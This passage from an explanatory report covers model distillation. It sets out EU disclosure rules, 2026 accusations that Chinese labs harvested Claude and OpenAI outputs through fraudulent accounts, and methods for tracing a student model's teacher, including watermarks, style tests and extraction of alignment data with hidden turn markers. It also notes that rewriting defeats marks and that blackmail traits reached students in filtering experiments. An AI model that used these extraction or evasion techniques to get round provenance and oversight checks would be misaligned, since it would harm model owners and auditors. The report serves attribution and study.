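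The form does require developers to name the models behind synthetic data. If a developer, or someone working for it, generated data to train directly on another model's output, the developer must name each general-purpose model on the market that was used and link to that model's own summary where one exists. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must give a general description. The rule explicitly covers distillation and AI feedback in reinforcement learning, so a developer that used Claude only as a grader would have to name it. The Commission's stated reason is partly commercial, to let companies find out whether others have used their models for distillation.

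There is a large gap, however, for public datasets of synthetic answers. A developer that downloads one reports it with other public datasets and has to name it only if it is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. Smaller datasets need only a general description, which doesn't have to mention that some of the content is synthetic.

If another developer used as much public text as Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo's base model, up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the 3% threshold would be about 177 billion tokens. Olmo's SFT set has about 20 billion tokens, or 0.3% of the total, so that developer could train on all of it without naming the dataset, let alone QwQ or R1. But a company that modifies someone else's model, and legally becomes the provider of the result, reports only the data used for the modification. If it used the same SFT set, the set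 would count as large and the company would have to name it.

The form also doesn't ask how much each teacher contributed. Developers report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A developer that took a thousand answers from GPT-4.1 and another that took a hundred million could therefore file identical entries. None of this information would help much in tracing traits, since nobody has to disclose the prompts or the answers.

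Few companies had complied by early 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January and found five. Many major providers had released updated models since the Commission published the form, but none of them had published a summary. They had some excuse, because the obligation began in August 2025 but wasn't enforced until August 2026, and models already on the market when it began have until August 2027. The EU's AI Office can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check whether a company has filled in the form correctly, but it won't check whether particular content went into a model, so a developer that leaves Claude off the list might be hard to catch.

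### The accusations of 2026

Most public claims about undisclosed teachers have come from the companies that made them. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee in writing that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI claimed that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning to longer processes that combined synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and preference training. The same day, Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

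Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three companies. It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, and the numbers were much larger. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the total for Alibaba, and Infobae gives totals for several others:

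| Company | Exchanges attributed to it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |

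These counts measure how much text the companies allegedly collected, not how much they trained on, since a developer may filter most of it out. The counts also don't show that a particular trait came from Claude. DeepSeek's February total is small for an SFT set, while Alibaba's is far larger than any set described above. A blanket statement that "Chinese labs distilled Claude" obscures this thousandfold difference.

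Anthropic stated in February that it had identified each company with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from what industry partners had seen. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. These are sensible grounds for identifying a customer, and Anthropic is well placed to judge them. However, its example prompt only approximates the ones it saw, and outsiders can't check the identification or the counts because its post describes the evidence without releasing it.

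In September, according to Infobae, Anthropic made a stronger claim about Alibaba, alleging that Claude's reasoning became SFT data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. A provider can't normally see what a customer does with a model's answers, but Anthropic may have known more than usual because Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to build its internal training infrastructure. If the allegation about Qwen is right, Claude is an ancestor of several widely used open models.

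OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users during a surge on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure that everyone involved was working together. It said the attempts hadn't necessarily succeeded, and it didn't disclose which models they targeted or how many of the users had ties to Moonshot. These accounts are evidence that somebody tried to collect training data, but much weaker evidence about what any of Moonshot's Kimi models was trained on.

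The US government has repeated and widened the accusations. A White House memorandum in April alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns, mainly from China. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the official behind the memorandum, claimed in July that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 for its new model Kimi K3. On 8 September three federal agencies issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, the agencies put the total at billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. That estimate is too vague to test, and it's unclear how much of it is independent of what the American companies told the government.

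The most recent accusation has the least evidence behind it. In October *The Information* reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that none of the three companies had confirmed the claim and that nobody had published logs, account records or training data to support it.

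### The replies

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. DeepSeek hadn't commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations by late February, according to Liu. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba didn't answer when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* asked it in June about an earlier letter from Anthropic. It also quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian isn't disinterested, since SenseTime was among the seven labs that Anthropic accused in September.

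Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. But a technically original model may still have been distilled partly from Claude.

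Chinese officials have denied the accusations and defended distillation. The embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September, the day after the federal advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). That defence is relevant to whether distillation is wrong, but it doesn't help establish whether a particular model learned from Claude. Officials were more conciliatory in private meetings in Chengdu in July, where they told American counterparts that they were open to acting on intellectual-property theft, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times, though they made no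 firm commitments.

The charge of double standards has some merit. American developers have also trained on other people's work without permission, and Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and got no answer. The accusers keep their training data private as well, so even with proof that Qwen had learned from Claude, anyone tracing Qwen's origins would reach another dataset they couldn't inspect.

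### Evidence the developers published themselves

In November, Reuters reviewed what Chinese developers had written about their own work, covering more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the o1 translations from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, The Straits Times describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming problems, and trained a smaller model to do the same.

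This is the best public evidence of which teacher models were used to train which students, because the people who trained the students named the teachers and had no obvious reason to invent them. But the students in these papers are not the models in dispute. The papers describe research projects, some of them small, and the fact that researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on a few thousand translated answers doesn't establish what Alibaba trained its released Qwen models on. Researchers who name their teacher in a paper are also unlikely to be typical of developers who would rather hide it.

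An auditor could settle the disputed cases by comparing Anthropic's logs of what Claude wrote with Alibaba's SFT data for Qwen, both of which are private. The auditor could count matching passages, though paraphrasing or translation would hide some. The matches would show which texts Alibaba used and who wrote them, and the auditor could then retrain a model without those texts to see which traits they caused. Neither company has offered such access, so outsiders have to look for signs of the teacher in the finished models.

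## Tests of whether one model was trained on another

The easiest test is to ask a model who made it, but the answer is weak evidence of distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes answers in English that it is Claude, which people often attribute to careless distillation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also sometimes claims in Chinese to be DeepSeek, though that doesn't prove that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. Better tests compare a model's writing with its suspected teacher's, or look for a mark that the owner of the teacher model hid in its answers.

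### Asking the model who made it

An experiment published in July 2026 measured how much training on a teacher's answers changes what a student says about its maker. The researchers collected several assistants' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, leaving out any that named a model or an AI company, and fine-tuned open models on them. As a control, they trained the same models on answers written by people. They then asked each student 22 questions about its identity eight times each, such as "who do you work for lol".

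After the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model was trained on the human answers, 2.8% of its replies identified it as Claude, compared with 52.8% after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers. Training on GPT-4o's answers raised the share of replies identifying it as GPT from 45.5% to 70.5%, while answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and the newer GPT-5.5 had little effect.

The name probably comes from pretraining. Olmo 3's pretraining text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times, and web text of this kind also includes labelled conversations with Claude. A base model can learn from such text how Claude writes and what name it uses. Training on Claude's style then leads the model to use that name, much as the persona selection model would predict. The Pythia models, whose pretraining text predates ChatGPT, showed no such effect. Students also tended to name an older, better-known model from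 their teacher's family, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet after training on Sonnet 4.

To separate style from content, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech ("Me talk place names by country") and trained three assistants on the rewritten answers. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 still gained 28 percentage points, compared with 66 from the original answers, so content also matters for some models.

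The name a model gives itself is a poor guide to which traits it has inherited from its teacher. After training on Sonnet 4's answers, the assistant version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of replies but kept its own positions on sensitive Chinese subjects. In all five replies about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, whereas Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested. Conmy's student, by contrast, inherited Gemma's despair but not its name.

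### What a claim to be Claude is worth

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it turns up when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a model that claims to be Claude, this likelihood ratio is

ratio = P(claims to be Claude, if it trained on Claude's answers) / P(claims to be Claude, if it didn't)

The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. If someone starts out thinking there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a model was trained on a particular teacher's answers, the last column below shows the probability they should assign after one claim.

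| Student and claim | Trained on the teacher | Trained on human answers | Ratio | Chance after one claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B base, "I am Claude" | 52.8% | 2.8% | 19 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, "I am Claude" | 40.3% | 4.0% | 10 | 53% |
| Olmo 3 32B base, "I am GPT" | 70.5% | 45.5% | 1.5 | 15% |
| A model that shows no effect | Same rate | Same rate | 1 | 10% |

Someone testing a released model doesn't know which row applies, because measuring the ratio takes two copies of the model, one trained on Claude's answers and one not, and outsiders have only the released copy. They can't use a ratio measured on another model either, because it varies so much between models. Nvidia's finished Nemotron assistants hardly changed what they said after training on any of the teachers, so whether they claimed to be Claude would be almost no evidence of whether they were trained on Claude's answers.

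Even the measured ratios are rough. Each student was trained once and gave 176 replies, so the 2.8% and 4.0% are five and seven replies. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-397B claimed to be Claude in only 0.6% of replies, and using that as the baseline would raise its ratio from 10 to 67. Asking a suspect model many more times would measure its own rate more precisely, but not the rate it would have had without Claude's answers. A model's claim to be Claude therefore justifies little more than running a better test.

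### Recognizing a teacher's style

Some tests work on any model after its release, because they need only text from that model and from the candidate teachers. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. It learns a separate model of how each family writes, then attributes a passage to the family whose model assigns its words the highest probability. A cap on each word's influence prevents a few unusual words from deciding the result.

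The classifier was right 99.7% of the time on passages like those in its training data. When both the subject matter and the model versions were new, accuracy fell to 74.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Ko and colleagues also tried it on distilled models whose teachers were known, and it identified the right teacher for every one. But the classifier always picks one of its candidates, so for a model with an unknown history, it shows only which candidate the model's writing most resembles.

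Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed a test that can decline to answer. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so "The answer is correct" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adjective, and counts sequences of three to five such tags. A candidate's average counts form its profile. The test then compares the student's distance from each profile with the distances of the other candidates:

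score = (student's distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of their distances

Suppose a student is 0.28 from GPT's profile and 0.30 from Claude's. If other models are typically 0.30 from GPT and 0.40 from Claude, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases, the student's scores are −0.4 for GPT and −2 for Claude. The student is unusually close to Claude, but about as close to GPT as other models are. The test selects the candidate with the lowest score only if that score is far enough below the second lowest.

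Jang and colleagues tried the test on 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two Qwen models, mostly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had distilled those two models from R1. The test traced all 12 to R1 on both maths and conversation prompts, and didn't attribute either of the original, undistilled Qwen models to R1. An older classifier that also relies on parts of speech traced nine of the 12 to R1 on maths prompts and one on conversation prompts. A teacher's sentence patterns can evidently survive substantial later training.

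In a second experiment, with 19 students for each kind of prompt, the test identified the teacher for 18 students on maths and 15 on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the test never identified one of the others as the teacher. But a test with a 15% false-positive rate would make no errors in 19 trials about one time in 20, so the likelihood ratio could be as low as five or six.

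The result also depends on which models are candidates. Adding close relatives of a candidate sharply reduced how often the test identified the exact teacher. Later fine-tuning can also hide an earlier teacher, and Jang and colleagues warn that failing to detect a teacher doesn't show that the developer never used it.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

With token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint, a tester can measure what training changed. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, have each candidate teacher answer the same prompts, and score the answers as

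score = average log probability under the student − average log probability under the earlier checkpoint

The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Ranking teachers by the student's probability alone identified the right one for hardly any of the students of Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS. With the earlier checkpoint's probability subtracted, the true teacher ranked first for all 19 students in the controlled experiments. It also ranked first among ten candidates for seven public models trained on R1's answers. In one test, the teacher could be identified after the student had trained on just 32 of its answers.

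Ranking the candidate teachers is easier than deciding whether any of them taught the student, which requires a threshold. Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of the 19 controlled students, but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning at length. When they set the threshold without examples from the teacher in question, the test also wrongly identified a teacher in five of 19 trials, which gives a likelihood ratio of less than 3.

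The method has a more serious problem with closed reasoning models. When the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the test no longer identified R1 as the teacher of any of the public models. Since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually hide or summarize their models' reasoning, the seven successes with R1 don't show that the test would work for GPT or Claude.

Rawat and colleagues also found a clue specific to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models. Students of o1 showed this preference more strongly than any of the comparison models. But one Gemma model that wasn't supposed to have learned from o1 showed a preference about half as strong, and they treat the clue only as supporting evidence.

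### Getting the training data back out

A model with open weights may repeat parts of its training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes a way to extract post-training examples, from both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The researchers began a prompt with the hidden markers that developers use to separate the turns of a conversation, and the models continued with something close to a training example. A base model trained on the recovered data regained a meaningful share of the original model's performance.

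Models often change a few unimportant words when they recite text, so the researchers used a second model to compare meaning. By a conservative estimate, counting only near-identical strings would have missed nine-tenths of what they recovered.

Matching by meaning is less useful for working out who wrote an example, because two assistants that solve the same maths problem may well write solutions with the same meaning. A long, distinctive passage that also appears in Anthropic's logs of Claude's answers would be much stronger evidence, but only Anthropic could check it. The paper also suggests that distillation indirectly trains a student on the teacher's own dataset, because teachers repeat parts of it in their answers. If an example turns up in both models, the student may have learned it from the teacher, or both developers may have used the same public dataset.

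### Marks planted in the teacher's answers

A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by watermarking its model's text in advance. A watermark is a statistical pattern, determined by a secret key, that is added to the text as the model writes. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that student models pick up traces of this pattern. The traces made it possible to detect with high confidence that a model had trained on watermarked text, which was difficult to do for ordinary text in realistic conditions.

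In one common scheme, the key and the last few tokens together determine a "green" half of the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favours green tokens. A student trained on the teacher's text learns a weaker version of the same preference. If a model has never learned from marked text, half of its tokens should be green on average, because the key is random. If a fraction *g* of *n* tokens is green, with each token following a different context, the probability of seeing at least that many by luck is at most

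*p* = exp(−2*n*(*g* − 0.5)²)

If 52% of 1,000 tokens are green, this bound is 0.45, which is no evidence. If 52% of 10,000 tokens are green, the bound is 0.0003, so a tester who can collect enough text can detect even a faint watermark.

#### Choosing words the student will learn

Favouring green tokens sometimes forces the teacher to use a worse word. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce the damage by concentrating on words that a student is likely to use. A stand-in for the unknown student supplies a probability *q* for each token, and the teacher's raw score for a token changes in proportion to

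*q* × (1 − *L*) if the token is green, and −*q* × *L* if it isn't

where *L* is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the stand-in gives "good" and "terrible" a probability of 0.40 each, and "great" and "fine" 0.10 each, and that "good" and "fine" are green. Then *L* is 0.50, and the changes are +0.20 for "good", +0.05 for "fine", −0.05 for "great" and −0.20 for "terrible". The ordinary scheme would raise "good" and "fine" by the same amount.

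Xu and colleagues tested the method on school maths problems with a student from a different family than the stand-in. It detected 55% of marked students and produced no false positives in 100 trials with unmarked ones. The ordinary green-list mark detected 24%, also with no false positives. But both marks lowered the teacher's accuracy to about two-thirds at these settings, compared with around 80% under weaker marks. Xu and colleagues expect a provider to mark only the answers it sends to suspicious customers, but detection becomes harder as the share of marked answers in the student's training data falls.

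#### Comparing the real key with decoys

Some watermarks leave the teacher's word probabilities unchanged overall. The key only supplies the apparent randomness with which the model picks among likely words. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for traces of such a mark with the help of a small clean model, which they call a probe:

1. Collect the suspect's answers and work out which small change to the probe's weights would make those answers more likely.
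2. Do the same for the teacher's answers, once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys that the provider never used.
3. Remove the kinds of change that clean models also produce, since these reflect the task and not the mark.
4. Rank all the keys by how well their change lines up with the suspect's.

If the suspect model was not trained on marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy. With 999 decoys, the real key would rank first by chance in one of every 1,000 tests, on average.

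Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models on watermarked maths reasoning from an open-weight teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The older test, which counts the tokens that the watermark favours, detected 29% and 1.3% respectively. The new test still worked after reinforcement learning and after compression of the student.

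At these rates, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 790 or 450, which should raise a 10% prior probability that one model was trained on the other to about 99% or 98%. The way the provider draws its keys fixes the false-positive rate, so, unlike with self-report, nobody has to guess how a model without that training would behave. The detection rates come from maths reasoning and from student models with up to 8.2 billion weights, so they may differ for other subjects and larger models.

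Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic now watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The watermark can't settle the accusations described above, because the exchanges behind them had taken place by July.

#### A mark in how answers end

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, put the mark in the sentence structure of a model's conclusions. Their method, PROSE, fine-tunes a model to end its answers on one subject with sentences that follow certain structures. A maths answer might end "After combining the amounts, the result comes to 42." The owner keeps the list of structures private. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that fit one of the structures. The words can vary as long as the relations between the parts of the sentence stay the same.

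Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked model and varied how many were about maths. With no maths answers, the test didn't detect the mark. With 50, or 5%, it found the mark in 57 of the student's 100 responses, and with more maths the count levelled off at around 90. Five other fingerprinting methods failed at every proportion. The mark differs in this from blackmail and censorship, which reached students in the filtering experiments even when the relevant subject was missing from the data.

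The test counts as positive at 22 responses or more. To set that threshold, Sun and colleagues first asked three unmarked models 100 questions each and found no matches. Since zero matches in 100 could still be luck, they assumed a rate of up to *p*₀ = 0.0295 per response, the highest that is consistent with the result at 95% confidence. For *M* = 100 questions and a false-positive rate *α* of at most 0.001, the threshold is

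*Mp*₀ + √((*M*/2) × ln(1/*α*)) = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.53, rounded up to 22

The student's 57 is far above that. But the calculation allows only for chance, and the three unmarked models were two sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama 3.2. An unrelated model that happened to end 30% of its maths answers in one of these ways would usually test positive. The stated rate of one in 1,000 holds only if other models write much like those three. Testing a larger and more varied set of unmarked models could show whether they do.

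Rewriting the teacher's answers before training generally weakens marks of this kind, so a negative result doesn't clear a developer.

### What a positive result proves

| Test | Who can run it | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Anyone | The model writes like that assistant, or its training included the name |
| Comparing style | Anyone who can query the student and the candidates | The student resembles one candidate unusually closely, perhaps because they share a source |
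| Comparing with an earlier checkpoint | Anyone with both checkpoints' token probabilities | Training between the two checkpoints moved the student towards that candidate's text |
| Recovering training examples | Anyone with the weights, though only the teacher's owner can check its logs | The student trained on text that matches the teacher's |
| Watermark or fingerprint | The holder of the key | The student, or a model it learned from, trained on marked text |
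| PROSE | The holder of the private structures | The same, if unmarked models rarely write that way |

The first three tests can wrongly identify one model as another's teacher when both learned from a common source. Rawat and colleagues, whose team includes a researcher at OpenAI, applied their method to models with disputed histories. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was closer to R1's text than its preview version had been, and DeepSeek released R1 between the two versions. When the method ranked possible teachers for R1, o1 and the QwQ preview both came near the top. The ranking can't show whether R1 learned from one or both of them, or whether DeepSeek and Alibaba both used text from o1. Rawat and colleagues call the results preliminary. If QwQ-32B did learn from R1, the two open teachers used for Olmo 3's reasoning data were related.

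A watermark is much better evidence that a student was exposed to the teacher's text, but it doesn't show how that text got into the training data. The developer may have bought the answers through an API, downloaded a public dataset of conversations, or trained on web pages where users had posted them. The watermark could also have passed through another student, although it would probably be weaker.

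None of these tests alone proves that the developer distilled the teacher directly. Proving that also requires evidence about the developer, such as account records. A provider could get some of that evidence from a watermark by using a different key for each suspicious customer. A positive result would then point to the account that received the text, though that customer could have passed it on to someone else.

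## Whether a student computes the way its teacher does

Proof that a student learned from a particular teacher doesn't show that it works out its answers in the same way. Suppose a student trains on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and it has to supply the recipient's name. It could pick the name that appears only once, or it could pick the first name in the text:

| Text to complete | Name that appears once | First name |
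|---|---|---|
| Training: "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" | Mary | Mary |
| Training: "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" | Anna | Anna |
| New: "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" | Mary | John |

Both procedures give the right answer for every training sentence, so SFT on these sentences doesn't favour the one the teacher uses. Their answers differ only when the order of the names changes. A more varied training set would rule out picking the first name, but no amount of text can distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. For example, a model could compute 347 × 28 as 347 × 30 minus 347 × 2, or as 300 × 28 plus 47 × 28, and get 9,716 either way.

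When two ways of computing an answer do give different results on some inputs, researchers can change one property of an input at a time and see whether teacher and student react alike. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this. The abstract of a workshop version, *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, reports that even the best distillation methods they found didn't transfer the teacher's mechanisms perfectly. One of these methods trains the student to match how the teacher's output responds to small changes in the input, which requires more information than the teacher's answers. However, *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* found that existing methods can pass on properties that the student wasn't trained to copy, such as which deliberately misleading inputs cause errors.

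### GPT-2 and a student half as deep

*What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, October 2026) compared the circuits of a teacher and its student head by head. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student was DistilGPT-2, which has six layers and 82 million weights. Both are tiny by current standards, but researchers had already traced several of GPT-2's circuits in detail.

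Much of the work in these circuits is done by attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-2 has 12 heads in each layer, and researchers number both heads and layers from 0. Faumi and Sumanathilaka chose two tasks with well-known circuits and wrote 1,000 prompts for each:

- Indirect object identification is the task from the table above. The model reads a text such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".
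- In the greater-than task, the model reads a text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32.

In GPT-2's circuit for identifying the indirect object, early heads detect a repeated name, later heads suppress that name, and "name movers" copy the remaining one to the end of the text. Most of these heads are in layers 6 to 11. In the greater-than circuit, heads in layers 0 and 1 register the starting year, and components in layers 9 to 11 do the comparison.

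| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: accuracy | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Indirect object: raw score of the right name minus the wrong one | 2.94 | −0.47 |
| Greater-than: accuracy | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Greater-than: probability given to later years | 0.855 | 0.750 |

On average, GPT-2 makes the right name about 19 times as likely as the wrong one. DistilGPT-2 favours the wrong name and scores below the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because the student favours whichever name has appeared more often, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka didn't test that.

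Several tests failed to find the circuit in the student. The GPT-2 layer that contributes most directly to the correct name adds 2.74 to that name's score advantage, while the student's best layer adds 0.017. Some of the student's attention heads have patterns that correlate with those of GPT-2's name movers, by as much as 0.78, but none attends more to the recipient's name than to the other name. The circuit has collapsed, which is less surprising given that the student usually gets the answer wrong and so can't be carrying out its teacher's method successfully.

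The greater-than task is more informative because the student can still do it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka say the student retains 87.7% of its teacher's performance, which is the ratio of their probabilities, 0.750/0.855. This ratio overstates what the student kept, since even a model that ignored the starting year would give some probability to later years. If such a model scored 0.50, the student would have kept only 70% of its teacher's advantage over that model.

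In GPT-2, much of the year comparison depends on head 1 of layer 9, which attends to the last two digits of the starting year. In DistilGPT-2, head 1 of layer 4 has nearly the same attention pattern, with an average correlation of 0.945, though this doesn't show that the two heads use the information in the same way. The layer that contributes most to the answer also shifts from 9 to 4. In activation patching, the two early heads that register the year mattered about as much in the student as in the teacher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka acknowledge that they haven't verified the whole chain from the year to the answer.

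### Why a high similarity score hid the loss

Before tracing the circuits, Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared the two models with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of how similar two sets of activations are. It works on models of different widths because it never compares their activations directly. Instead, it asks whether texts that look alike to one model also look alike to the other:

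1. Run the same texts through both models and save one layer's activations from each.
2. For every pair of texts *i* and *j*, compute how similar their activations are in the teacher, *K*ᵢⱼ, and in the student, *L*ᵢⱼ, after subtracting each model's average activations.
3. Measure how well the two tables of similarities match:

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² × Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means the two layers arrange the texts the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 means the arrangements have nothing in common. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used 1,000 short children's stories and a version of the formula that corrects for sample size.

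Each student layer was compared with the teacher layer at the same relative depth, so the student's last layer was paired with the teacher's last. The average similarity (CKA) was 0.921. It was almost exactly 1 for early layers, 0.967 for middle ones and 0.790 for late ones. When layers were matched by number instead, layer 5 scored only 0.314, so the student seems to go through the same stages as its teacher in half as many layers.

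One of the two circuits was gone, even though an average of 0.921 would suggest a faithful copy. Near-perfect early layers raise the average, but the name movers work in later layers. The stories also contained few occasions to use the circuit, and averaging the activations over every token in a story dilutes what happens at the one token where the model has to produce a name.

CKA also gives most weight to whatever varies most between texts. Suppose that a teacher's activations vary in two independent ways, with the topic of the text and with who receives an object, and that the variation with topic is three times as large. A student that represents the topic perfectly and the recipient not at all would still score

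9² / (√(9² + 1²) × 9) = 0.994

The late layers' score of 0.790 indicates that something has changed. But both circuits depend on those layers, and we can't tell from the score that one survived and the other didn't. Faumi and Sumanathilaka make the same argument about perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. That argument is weaker, because the student's perplexity was about 50% higher than its teacher's, which was already a warning sign.

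An earlier study of the same two models had a similar problem with a measure designed to focus on the task. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) paired each component of the teacher with its closest match in the student, then scored each pair on how similar the activations were and how much each component mattered to the task. The overall score for the indirect-object task was 0.918 out of 1, although the student couldn't do the task in that study either. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which has a different design and learned from a different teacher, scored 0.765 on the same measure for another task, so a score above 0.9 is weaker evidence of similar computation than it looks.

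In more direct tests, Haskins and Adams gave GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2 number sequences to continue (1, 2, 3, then 4) and switched off one attention head at a time. Without the head that works out the next number, GPT-2's score fell by 35% and DistilGPT-2's by 78%. The student had dropped one of the teacher's heads and merged the work of two other components into one. Students of BERT and Llama 3.1 8B also depended more on individual components than their teachers did. The Llama student was slightly better at the task than its teacher, so this difference couldn't be detected from its answers.

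### What the student started with

DistilGPT-2 had several advantages that a student of Claude or GPT-4.1 would lack. Its developers built it from every other layer of GPT-2 and trained it to match GPT-2's probabilities for each token. It also used GPT-2's tokenizer and learned from the same kind of web text.

The circuit may have survived because the student's layers were copied from the teacher, rather than because training rebuilt it. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the student as actively remapping the comparison from layer 9 to layer 4, but the head is number 1 in both layers. Head numbers also match in Haskins and Adams's number circuit, where head 4 of the teacher's layer 4 corresponds to head 4 of the student's layer 2, and head 11 of layer 7 to head 11 of layer 3. If training had rebuilt these functions from scratch, each would have had a one-in-12 chance of ending up at the same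 number, so it is more likely that the student started with these heads and kept them.

If the student did receive a copy of layer 9, it also started with two of GPT-2's name movers and lost their function. The heads that suppress the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, so the student may have lacked some of the input that the name movers need. Faumi and Sumanathilaka propose, as a candidate explanation, that a circuit survives if its steps fit within the student's depth. Two circuits in one pair of models aren't enough to test this against the alternatives.

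None of this shows that black-box distillation preserves circuits. A student from another family, trained only on text, doesn't start with heads copied from its teacher or learn to match its teacher's probabilities. The collapse doesn't carry over to such a student either, because ordinary SFT doesn't halve the number of layers. The base model may already have learned its own way of identifying indirect objects in pretraining, and SFT on a teacher's answers might leave it unchanged. In the subliminal learning experiments, the students that came to share a steering vector with their teachers had also started from their teachers' weights.

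### Training for internal agreement

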